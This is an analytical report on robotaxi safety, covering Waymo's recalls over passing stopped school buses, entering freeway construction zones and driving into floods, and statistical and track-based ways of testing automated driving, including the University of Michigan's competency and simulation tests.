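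Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, was collecting recordings from its bus cameras. Topka (2025) wrote to Waymo on November 24 for NHTSA's defects office about 19 incidents there (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described Waymo's updates as "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

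Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company blames a bad interaction between two parts of its software. Its cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on to clear the way.

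The feature had caused no such trouble before the prediction method changed, so engineers testing each part separately could easily have missed the problem. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo installed a fix that prioritizes staying stopped over making way.

The recall doesn't account for every incident. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, but by December 1 it had received 20 from Austin alone, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At least eight therefore had another cause, or one that Waymo had not established. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* notes that the district counted incidents from the first week of classes in August, before the faulty software was in wide use.

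The Atlanta case may be another exception. Waymo says the first known example of the defect occurred on September 22, the day of the Atlanta incident. But Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA describes one that stopped. If these are the same encounter, Waymo blamed the viewing angle in October and the car's tendency to make way in December.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

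At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the repair, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a five-lane road with no central divider. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the lane beside it.

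The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles passed the bus altogether, and nobody crashed.

The recall repair keeps cars from setting off to make way for the bus. It would not have helped here, because this car stopped correctly and left after a human agent gave it a wrong answer. The wording of the question may have contributed. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its lights were on, so an agent might answer "No" after mistaking it for an ordinary bus, or after recognising a school bus but missing its lights. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain the mistake.

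A single "No" is also less reliable than it seems if the software already had strong evidence that the signals were on. Suppose that, given this evidence, there is a 90% chance the signals are on, and that agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are on in 900, and agents wrongly say "No" in 18. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly say "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers are wrong, or almost one in six.

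Asking a second agent would reduce this to about one in 270 if the two made mistakes independently, but people looking at the same unclear picture probably wouldn't. Waiting until the bus retracts its arms or drives away would be safer and would usually delay the car by a minute or two.

These incidents involve at least three failures, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

| Failure | Example | Possible repair |
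|---|---|---|
| Not recognising the signal | Atlanta, on Waymo's account | Detect buses better from the side, and assume the signals are on if children are getting off |
| Not staying stopped | The defect in the recall | Rank the stop above making way for the bus |
| Relying on a wrong answer | Austin, January 12 | Require stronger evidence than one reply before moving |

Two days later, another Waymo passed an Austin bus on a route for students with special needs. The NTSB is investigating both incidents. By late January the district had documented 23 such incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

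### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". On January 12, people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus, which at first seems to support his claim.

But that count leaves out everyone who stopped. If 20 human drivers reached the bus and five passed it, their failure rate was 25%. The only Waymo there also passed it. One morning can't settle the question, and human drivers on that street seem to have behaved unusually badly.

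A fair comparison between Waymos and human drivers requires knowing how often each encounters a stopped school bus. Waymos in Austin committed about 1.5 violations a week up to November 20, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. That would be one violation per 1,000 encounters if they met 1,500 stopped buses a week, but one per 100 if they met 150. If human drivers committed one violation per 300 encounters, Waymo's rate would be lower than theirs in the first case and three times as high in the second.

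Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but Peña's statement gave no rate for human drivers or for Waymo. On December 3, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). Outsiders can't check Peña's claim until that figure is public. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians can't substitute for it, because that rate covers all kinds of driving.

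The average human driver is also a low standard, because careful drivers almost never pass a school bus with its stop arm out. Illegal passes by Waymos and by human drivers may not be equally dangerous. A Waymo that slows or stops and then creeps past with its sensors working is less likely to hit a child than a distracted driver doing 35 mph. But a child who sees a car stop may assume it will wait.

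### Why the counts differ

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the repair was adequate. Reports on the case give many different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2,000 vehicles | NHTSA's estimate of the fleet in October 2025 |
| 3,067 vehicles | Driverless-capable Waymos that had run the faulty software |
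| 2,895 vehicles | Those covered by the recall query |
| 19, 20 and 23 incidents | Austin's running total in late November, on December 1 and in late January |
| 6 incidents | Those that Atlanta's public schools recorded |
| 12 citations | Those that Waymo linked to the recalled defect |
| 8 citations | Austin citations listed in the recall query |

The recall query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall, perhaps because Waymo had retired some. The eight citations come from Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small website whose writer read NHTSA's opening document. According to the article, NHTSA treats its total as confidential.

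NHTSA found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the repair date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reports this finding alongside 19 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. Most of those 25 almost certainly happened before Waymo finished installing the repair, although readers could easily conclude the opposite, because NHTSA already knew of all 19 Austin incidents one week after the installation was finished.

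If NHTSA's total includes those 19, it must also include a similar number of later ones, and probably more. Many of these may not have led to a citation. In its December questions, NHTSA counted any allegation that a Waymo had passed a bus that was loading, unloading or starting to extend its stop arm.

### Testing whether the repair worked

The fact that most incidents came after the fix is little evidence that it failed unless we know how often the cars met school buses before and after. Here is an invented example with 25 incidents.

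| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters with stopped buses | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 15 |
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Most of the incidents came after the fix, yet the rate halved. If the fix had made no difference, each incident would have had a 75% chance of falling in the later period, because 75% of the encounters did. One would then expect about 19 of the 25 incidents after the fix. The chance of seeing 15 or fewer is:

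P(15 or fewer) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(25 − k), for k from 0 to 15 ≈ 0.07

C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 25 incidents came after the fix. A useless fix would produce a result at least this good about 7% of the time. This is moderate evidence of an improvement, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a 79% fall in the incident rate to a 24% rise.

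Fifteen illegal passes in 30,000 encounters may be a real improvement and still be too many. A regulator also has to know whether the later passes had the same cause as the earlier ones. Suppose the defect caused all 10 of the early incidents but only five of the later ones, and the other 10 followed wrong answers from remote agents. If the fix had done nothing, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance that five or fewer of the 15 defect incidents across both periods would fall in the later one. The fix would almost certainly have worked, although Waymos would still be passing school buses illegally. Somebody who doesn't know the dates should sort the incidents by cause, because the company has an interest in finding new causes for the later ones.

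The test assumes that incidents were equally likely to be recorded in both periods, but publicity can change how many get reported. If witnesses and schools reported only half of the incidents before the fix and all of them afterwards, the 10 recorded early incidents represent 20 actual ones, and the rate fell by 75% instead of 50%. Cameras on buses reduce this problem if the same number of buses carry them and someone keeps checking the recordings. Cars also encounter fewer school buses during school holidays, so it is better to measure incidents per encounter than per week.

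Dates can also mislead when a company installs software gradually. A car involved in a violation on November 10, 2025 may or may not have had Waymo's repair, so analysts should sort incidents by the software version each car was running. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five Austin violations came after Waymo had told the district about a fix. It is unclear which fix this was, because Waymo had already announced some improvements in October, and the November release contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses.

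Later updates make incident counts after a fix even harder to interpret. In the invented example, suppose all 15 later incidents happened in the first 10,000 encounters after the fix, and none happened in the next 20,000, which followed another update. The first fix achieved nothing, since the incident rate rose after it, but the second probably worked. An analyst who combined the two periods would wrongly credit the first fix with the improvement.

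Companies also tend to repair software after an unusually bad run. Waymo's engineers found the school bus defect while investigating an increase in incidents. Some of that increase may have been chance, in which case the rate would probably have fallen a little even without a repair.

### No citations since March

In response to the recall query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". It could still have received citations for about four months after the repair. Its statement is also compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened before April or didn't lead to citations.

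If the claim is right, it is good evidence that something improved. Allowing for the summer holidays, there were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the recall query. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have had about 30. By a common rule of thumb, if something never happens in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n. For 20 weeks, that limit is 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the earlier rate.

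This calculation assumes that Austin still checks its cameras and issues citations as before, and that Waymo's cars still drive near the city's school buses at the same times. If Waymo had routed its cars away from the buses, citations would have stopped even if the cars behaved no differently beside a bus. Bot Mutiny could not verify the claim. Austin's records could confirm it, and Waymo's count of bus encounters would show how strong that evidence is. Even then, the improvement might have come from an update in spring 2026 rather than the repair that NHTSA is examining.

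### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks in 2026, and its first measures did not end it. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company describes six incidents in Phoenix in April in which its cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. Then, on May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes.

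Elliot Slade was riding in a Waymo that month when it drove through a construction zone. He told CBS News that there were signs, lights and police ahead, and that the car "sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). This is one frightened passenger's account, but Waymo's own description of the defect also includes cars entering construction zones "at speed".

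Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It attributes the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a driving-policy failure and the second is a perception failure. Waymo's update addresses both and slows the car when it may already be in a construction zone.

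Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on June 17 and described the remedy only in general terms. Its amended filing of July 2 gives the details and lists June 25 as the date Waymo returned to freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July, but the company's filing is the better source.

In early November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol officers slow the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesperson, who told the outlet that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing,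 according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo said the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway driving everywhere else while it evaluated its performance. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

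The federal recall file contains Waymo's own account of the spring incidents. The main evidence for the November incidents is the DMV's statement, which CBS News and KQED both quote.

Thirteen cars entered construction zones in the incidents Waymo lists before the recall, and three did so afterwards. These incidents were not independent. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day and all seven in the Bay Area on another, perhaps because cars with the same software kept meeting the same closure. The incidents happened on three days before the recall and at least one day after it, which is too few to show whether the rate fell. The school bus test calls for the same caution because it treats incidents as independent.

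The November incidents show that the repair was incomplete, but not why. The attempt to pass the highway patrol may have had nothing to do with recognising cones.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo acknowledges in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The fault was therefore in the car's decision to continue rather than in its sensors.

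Slowing down is a good response to most uncertain hazards, but it helps much less with deep water, where even a slow car can lose control. The cautious choice was to stop before the water and turn round.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, but it did not have a repair ready. On the day of the incident, it began changing its maps and weather rules to keep cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. Transport Topics reports that Waymo also suspended service in San Antonio for a time. NHTSA acknowledged the recall, noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and asked for an amended report.

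The restrictions apparently did not keep every car out of floodwater. According to CBS News, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets.

### When the ordinary rules stop applying

In each of these cases, something in the scene changes what the car should do with a road that otherwise looks usable.

| Scene | Ordinary assumption | What overrides it |
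|---|---|---|
| School bus with its stop arm out | A car may use a clear lane | The signal closes the road until the children are safe |
| Cones across a freeway lane | A lane on the map is open, and a wide enough gap is passable | The road crew has closed the lane |
| Highway patrol traffic break | A car may overtake slower vehicles | The patrol car is setting the speed for everyone |
| Flooded road | A slower approach makes a hazard manageable | No speed is safe if the water is too deep |

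A planner that checks only for collisions would allow many of these choices, because the lane past the bus may be empty and the gap between two cones may be wide enough for a car. Human drivers know what the cones mean and expect workers behind them even when they see none. Dark traffic signals also change the rules of a junction, but they caused a different problem in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars had the right rule but waited for someone to confirm it.

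In the school bus recall and at least part of the construction recall, the software gave too much weight to another sensible aim: not blocking a bus in the first case, and avoiding some other hazard on the freeway in the second. One remedy is to make obeying the stop arm and the cones always take priority. This seems right for school buses, since a car that is already stationary rarely has a safety reason to drive past one. But a strict rule against crossing cones could be dangerous, because a driver about to hit a stopped truck at 60 mph should swerve into an empty closed lane if that is the only way to avoid the crash. The policy therefore has to distinguish an emergency from a slight preference for another lane.

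New examples can teach the software to recognise particular layouts of cones or buses, but there will always be others. A more general defence is for the car to slow down, while it still has room to stop, when it detects flashing lights, people in the road or other indications that the usual rules may not apply. It would sometimes slow down unnecessarily, and on a freeway it would have to slow gradually because unexpected braking can cause a rear-end crash.

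### Restricting the car or repairing it

Regulators and companies can respond to failures like these by restricting where and when the vehicle drives, changing its behaviour, or both. Restrictions are quicker to introduce. Waymo limited its driving near floods on the day of the San Antonio incident, without first having to solve the problem of judging deep water. Restrictions are also easier for outsiders to check than software updates. A passer-by who sees a driverless Waymo on a California freeway knows that something has gone wrong, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether an update has changed how the vehicle ranks two hazards.

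The main disadvantage of restrictions is the loss of service. Austin wanted Waymo to avoid more than eight hours a day, including much of the time when people travel to work. Some of those passengers would have gone with human drivers, who also pass school buses and may crash more often. Keeping robotaxis off freeways sends some of them onto surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions. Restrictions also work poorly when nobody knows in advance where the hazard will be, as with a sudden flood or an emergency lane closure.

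California's updated regulations allow a more flexible restriction. Officials responding to a public safety problem can close an area to automated vehicles until the problem ends, and any vehicles already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This could keep robotaxis out of a flooded district without ending service in the rest of the city, but officials would have to learn about the flooding before a robotaxi reaches it.

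A restriction makes most sense when the possible harm is severe, the time and place are predictable, and the company hasn't explained all the failures. Austin's school hours met these conditions fairly well. Waymo had a reasonable argument for refusing a restriction in early December, because it had found a defect and installed a repair across the fleet. But the defect did not explain all the citations, and the January incidents made its argument look much weaker. A narrower restriction might have been enough, such as keeping empty cars, like the one on East Oltorf Street, off streets with bus stops during those hours.

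Restricting first and repairing afterwards also requires a test for when to lift the restriction. The California DMV wants Waymo to show that it has taken "effective corrective actions", which could mean a description of new software or a record of how it performs. Suppose Waymo's cars used to enter one in every 1,000 freeway closures they met. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had at least halved, they would have to pass about 6,000 closures in a row without entering any. The cars could do this without endangering road crews if a trained driver sat behind the wheel, but Waymo would have to count every time the driver had to intervene as a failure.

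## Controlled tests of driving behaviour

Waymo's cars could take months or years to pass the thousands of freeway closures on public roads that would show whether a repair worked. On a test track, engineers can set out the same cones every ten minutes, make the scene harder to interpret, and send human drivers through it for comparison. The drawback is that they have to decide beforehand what the vehicle will encounter.

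Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a detailed example in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* explains the method, and *Part II* gives the results. The team wants an independent body to test automated vehicles without access to the software. Their Behavioral Competency Test puts a vehicle through set encounters, much as a driving examiner might. An earlier version of the paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), called it the Driver Licensing Test. Their Driving Intelligence Test puts the vehicle into simulated traffic and estimates how often it would crash.

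### How the competency test works

1. The team chooses 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, turning left across traffic and stopping for a pedestrian. The types of crash these cover made up 63% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.
2. They describe most encounters with two numbers. For a pedestrian, these are the distance ahead and the walking speed.
3. They find realistic values in recordings of real traffic, including 11,701 examples of one car cutting in front of another.
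4. They grade most cases by comparing the required deceleration with how hard human drivers brake in such recordings.
5. They draw cases from the low, medium and high grades, with more from the hardest. This produced 783 cases.
6. They run each case three times. A single collision in any run fails the vehicle on that skill.

For a pedestrian crossing the road, the grades are:

| Risk | Braking needed | Compared with human drivers |
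|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.33 m/s² | Among the gentlest fifth of recorded braking |
| Low | 0.33 to 1.96 m/s² | Between the gentlest fifth and the hardest tenth |
| Medium | 1.96 to 3.78 m/s² | In the hardest tenth, but not the hardest 1% |
| High | 3.78 to 7.06 m/s² | In the hardest 1% |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | More than a dry road allows |

The team leaves out trivial cases because almost any vehicle would pass them, and infeasible ones because none could.

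### Autoware's results

Liu and colleagues tried the test on Autoware.Universe, open-source Level 4 software that many researchers use. It is not a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledge that it may not perform as well as a system like Waymo's. In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. Its eight failures included these three:

| Encounter | Runs | Collisions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
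| Autoware turns left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 7 | 2.6% |
| Another car turns left across Autoware's path | 297 | 165 | 56% |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78 | 79% |

These are shares of deliberately difficult runs, so Autoware wouldn't necessarily hit four in five of the pedestrians it met on a street, where most crossings are easy and people often stop for a car.

Autoware still did very poorly with pedestrians, given that it was driving at only 11 mph. A car can stop from that speed in under 9 metres with a one-second response and comfortable braking, but Autoware hit some pedestrians who had stepped out more than 20 metres ahead. When it braked, it usually started one to three seconds after the pedestrian stepped out and braked too gently. At a marked crosswalk, it began braking within 1.5 seconds and hit nobody in 150 runs.

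The team bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact position of every object, which rules out a failure to detect the pedestrian. The fault must have been in the software's predictions, its choices or its control of the brakes. The contrast with the crosswalk suggests that the software made too little allowance for what pedestrians might do elsewhere. An analyst with only a bystander's video could not have narrowed down the cause this far.

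The 56% figure needs careful interpretation because braking could not have prevented 63 of the 165 collisions, though accelerating might have. In those 63, the other car began to turn when Autoware was about to enter the shared patch of road or was already in it. Autoware had more time in the other 102. It never braked in 23 of them, and in the rest it typically began braking 2.3 seconds after the other car started to turn.

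Running each case three times helped reveal inconsistent behaviour. In one case with a right-turning car, Autoware braked and avoided a collision in two runs but did not brake in the third. Three runs can still miss occasional failures, since a vehicle that fails a case one time in ten will pass all three runs about 73% of the time.

The team chose enough cases to claim 95% confidence in a pass, but that figure assumes that a vehicle that passes one case would also pass similar ones. This was not always true of Autoware. In one group of four cases, an oncoming car drifted into Autoware's lane with 2.18 to 2.28 seconds left before impact. Autoware avoided a collision in all three runs of one case, but crashed in all nine runs of the other three.

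### What a pass can hide

Liu and colleagues also place each run without a collision in one of five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. They use different measures for different skills, including these:

| Category | Closest distance to the shared patch of road | Post-encroachment time | Time gap when following a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Under 0.5 m | Under 1 s | Under 0.5 s |
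| Assertive | 0.5 to 3 m | 1 to 1.5 s | 0.5 to 0.9 s |
| Normal | 3 to 8 m | 1.5 to 2 s | 0.9 to 2.2 s |
| Conservative | 8 to 15 m | 2 to 5 s | 2.2 to 3 s |
| Ultra-conservative | 15 m or more | 5 s or more | Over 3 s |

The category depends on the least cautious measure, so a vehicle that stops well back from a pedestrian but then drives off just behind them counts as aggressive.

Autoware passed the test in which a car in the next lane drifts into its path, with no collisions in 108 runs. But 51% of those runs were aggressive as the cars closed in on each other. In 31 of them, Autoware's front moved ahead of the other car's rear, so the two were partly side by side while the other car was still moving over. A defensive driver would usually have dropped back. When turning left, Autoware collided seven times and had another 18 runs with a post-encroachment time under one second. Counting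 only collisions would not distinguish those 18 from runs with plenty of room.

The categories can also miss poor caution if testers measure the wrong thing. In another test that Autoware passed, a stopped car partly blocked the lane. In a third of the runs, Autoware drove past without stopping, once only 24 centimetres from the car. The team appears to have counted all these runs as normal, because its only measure for this skill was how far from the car Autoware stopped. Autoware also passed the traffic-light test with every run rated normal, although it stopped beyond the stop line all 98 times, typically by about a metre.

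"Normal" on this scale means roughly what ordinary drivers do. Smith System's instructors ask for a following gap of at least 4 seconds, which is ultra-conservative on this scale. A defensive vehicle should probably score as conservative on following gap. Liu and colleagues have a reason to treat excess caution as a fault, since a vehicle that brakes much earlier or harder than others expect may be hit from behind, but that is a weak reason to mark down a long gap.

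### A Tesla on the test track

The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 at Mcity, the university's test track. The car ran an old version of Full Self-Driving, 12.5.5, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The testers mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for a real car to drive over. In five cases, the dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in five others, the dummy child crossed away from a crosswalk. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten.

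This shows that outsiders can test a commercial car with little more than a precise GPS receiver attached to it. Ten passes are much weaker evidence about how well the car drives, because a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

### Making rare mistakes common

The competency test covers only the encounters the team thought of. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the vehicle drives laps of a simulated Mcity with traffic lights, roundabouts and other cars. Each simulated driver has a small chance of temporarily failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. The team adjusts these chances until the mix of simulated crashes resembles that of real crashes.

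Serious mistakes are so rare that the vehicle might drive hundreds of thousands of simulated miles between crashes. To save time, the simulator looks for moments when another driver's mistake could cause a crash. It multiplies the probability of each possible manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a collision. It then makes the most threatening vehicle much more likely to do something dangerous, while the others drive normally.

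Counting the resulting crashes directly would make the vehicle look far too dangerous. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in ordinary traffic / probability of the run in the altered traffic

estimated crash rate = sum of the weights of the runs that end in a crash / number of runs

Here is an invented example. In ordinary traffic, one oncoming driver in 10,000 turns across the vehicle's path without looking. In the altered traffic, one in 10 does, so each of these encounters has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1, or 0.001. In 1,000 simulated encounters, about 100 drivers turn without looking, and the vehicle crashes into 20 of them:

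estimated crash rate = 20 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00002

The crash rate is one in 50,000 encounters. This matches a direct calculation, because the mistake happens once in 10,000 encounters and the vehicle crashes after a fifth of those mistakes. In ordinary simulated traffic, the team would have needed about a million encounters to see 20 crashes.

The estimate can depend heavily on a few runs. The other 900 encounters, in which the oncoming driver behaves normally, each have a weight of about 1.1. If the vehicle crashed in one of them, that crash would add more than 50 times as much to the estimate as the other 20 crashes combined. Anyone who publishes such a rate should also report how many crashes it is based on and their weights.

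After about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles (3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile). Their figure for human drivers in Michigan is about once every 333,000 miles (3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile). The comparison is rough, because the simulator counts contacts at under 5 mph and official records miss many minor crashes. But even if people crashed ten times as often as the records show, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as they do.

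The simulated traffic also exposed specific faults. When Autoware had priority on a roundabout, it did not yield to drivers who were clearly about to push in, and responded only once they had entered its path. This is a failure of defensive driving in the strictest sense, because Autoware relied on the other driver to obey the rules. In another case, Autoware had a green light to turn left but stopped for a car on the cross street, because it ignored that car's red light and predicted that the car would keep going. The stop blocked the junction unnecessarily, although it looked cautious.

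The team repeated the test with a real Lincoln on the empty track, where all the other traffic was simulated. When one of the simulated cars ran a red light, the Lincoln slowed but still hit it. Liu and colleagues think a more proactive response could have avoided the collision.

### Company simulations, track tests and road examinations

Companies run far larger simulations. They can replay real encounters, as Waymo did in the Chandler simulations, and inspect their own software. But outsiders can seldom repeat the work. Liu and colleagues reviewed published accounts from Waymo, Cruise and Aurora, a self-driving truck company, and found that most details of the testing were inaccessible.

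Track tests by government and consumer bodies are easier to compare. The US government's New Car Assessment Program, its European counterpart Euro NCAP and the IIHS all test features such as automatic emergency braking in set scenarios. The testers normally choose how fast the car approaches a dummy. This makes the braking test fair, but it can't show what speed the car would have chosen itself.

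An examiner on a public road can judge that choice, but cannot control which hazards arise. In April 2026, the San Antonio television station KSAT took Marc Alonso, a certified administrator of state driving tests, on two Waymo rides. In its report, *‘I would probably give it a high B’* (2026), he gives the first ride that grade despite a close call with a large truck and a following distance that he would not allow his students. On the return trip, he failed another Waymo that went aggressively through a yellow light and did not stop at a stop sign.

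Two rides are too few to grade Waymo's driving in general, and this was not an official examination. The grades may differ only because the cars met different situations. But Alonso noticed behaviour that a collision count leaves out, such as following too closely. A driving test works reasonably well for people because someone who handles ordinary streets competently can probably handle a slightly unusual one. That inference is weaker for software, which can do something no learner would do even after half an hour of smooth driving.

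| Test | What the tester controls | Who chooses the approach speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company simulation | Everything | Usually the vehicle's software | Outsiders can rarely check it |
| Consumer track test | The whole encounter | Usually the tester | It scores one feature |
| Michigan competency test | When and where the other road user moves | The vehicle | The testers fit the cases to the vehicle's speed |
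| Road examination | Little more than the route | The vehicle | Hazards are few and differ each time |

### Reasons to doubt a test result

Simulated drivers may be unrealistic. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that drivers replayed from a recording can't react to anything new the vehicle does. If a robotaxi pulls out in front of one, the recorded driver hits it even if a real person would have braked. Drivers that follow simple rules are too accommodating, so a robotaxi that forces its way into small gaps may never crash as a result. Models trained on everyday driving have hardly any crashes to learn from.

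The Michigan team's simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. This is reassuring, but the team tuned the simulated drivers' mistakes to match crash records, which accounts for some of the agreement. A simulation can also produce the right number of crashes while misrepresenting how drivers behave in the seconds before them. For example, if its drivers never hesitate or wave someone through, it will give a wrong estimate of how well a robotaxi handles drivers who do.

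Tests that bypass perception make a vehicle look better than it is. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of automated vehicles crossing a junction without signals, and corrupted what the vehicle perceived in about half of them. Missed objects, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Another error, which they call linear drift, reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision, so a test that counted only collisions would not have detected its effect.

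A company may also train its software on the test. Prada (2026), in *Why Researchers Are Making Self-Driving Cars Run Over Elephants*, reports that self-driving cars look better in predictable evaluations than in strange situations, such as meeting a simulated elephant. Ordinary encounters probably matter more than strange ones. Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The best defence against training on the test is to publish the scoring rules but draw fresh cases each time. The Driving Intelligence Test similarly varies its traffic at random. Practising for such a test is mostly harmless, because the tester wants companies to train their software on thousands of different hidden pedestrians.

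Software updates can make test results out of date. During the Michigan project, Autoware's developers fixed a fault that had left it stuck at a roundabout, so the version the team tested was no longer current. Updates can also make driving worse, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around stopped school buses. Testers should therefore report the software version with each result. The company could repeat the simulated cases for every release, and an independent tester could repeat a random sample on the track after any major change.

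### A test of caution near hidden pedestrians

The Michigan competency test can fail to penalise a vehicle for driving too fast. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 4 metres ahead. At 11 mph, the vehicle must brake at 3.1 m/s² to stop in time, which makes this a medium-risk case. At 20 mph, the Tesla's speed on the track, it must brake at 10 m/s², which makes the case infeasible, so the testers leave it out. The NIEON reaction model has the same limitation because it copies the vehicle's own approach speed. The pedestrians in the Michigan test also walk along the roadside before they cross, so none of them steps out from behind an obstacle.

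A test of caution should score the approach separately from the collision. One way to run it on a track is as follows.

1. Line up five stopped cars beside a lane with a 25 mph limit. Put up a school sign, open some of the car doors, and place a few adult and child dummies on the pavement. Give the company the map information it would have for a real school.
2. Prepare a second scene with the same cars but no school, open doors or dummies.
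3. Have careful drivers go through both scenes as part of a longer route, without telling them which stretch matters. Find the speed that nine in ten of them stay below in the school scene.
4. Send the automated vehicle through each scene 40 times, varying the layout of the cars. Record its speed and side gap over the 10 metres before the hiding place.
5. In ten of the school runs, picked at random, move a child dummy out from between two cars when the vehicle is 3 to 8 metres away.
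6. Fail the approach if the vehicle exceeds the careful drivers' limit in eight or more of the 40 school runs. Score contact separately, by impact speed.

All 40 school runs count towards the approach score, because the vehicle sets its speed before it can detect whether a child is coming. By definition, careful drivers exceed the limit in one run in ten, or about four in 40. A vehicle that did the same would have a 4% chance of failing, while one that exceeded the limit in 30% of runs would have about a 94% chance. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but software may do almost the same thing every time, so the layout has to vary.

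The next table shows why contact alone is a poor measure. Both vehicles respond in 0.3 seconds and brake at 8 metres per second squared.

| Distance at which the child appears | Vehicle approaching at 13 mph | Vehicle approaching at 17 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 5 metres | Stops in time | Hits the dummy at 8 mph |
| 3 metres | Hits the dummy at 8 mph | Hits the dummy at 15 mph |

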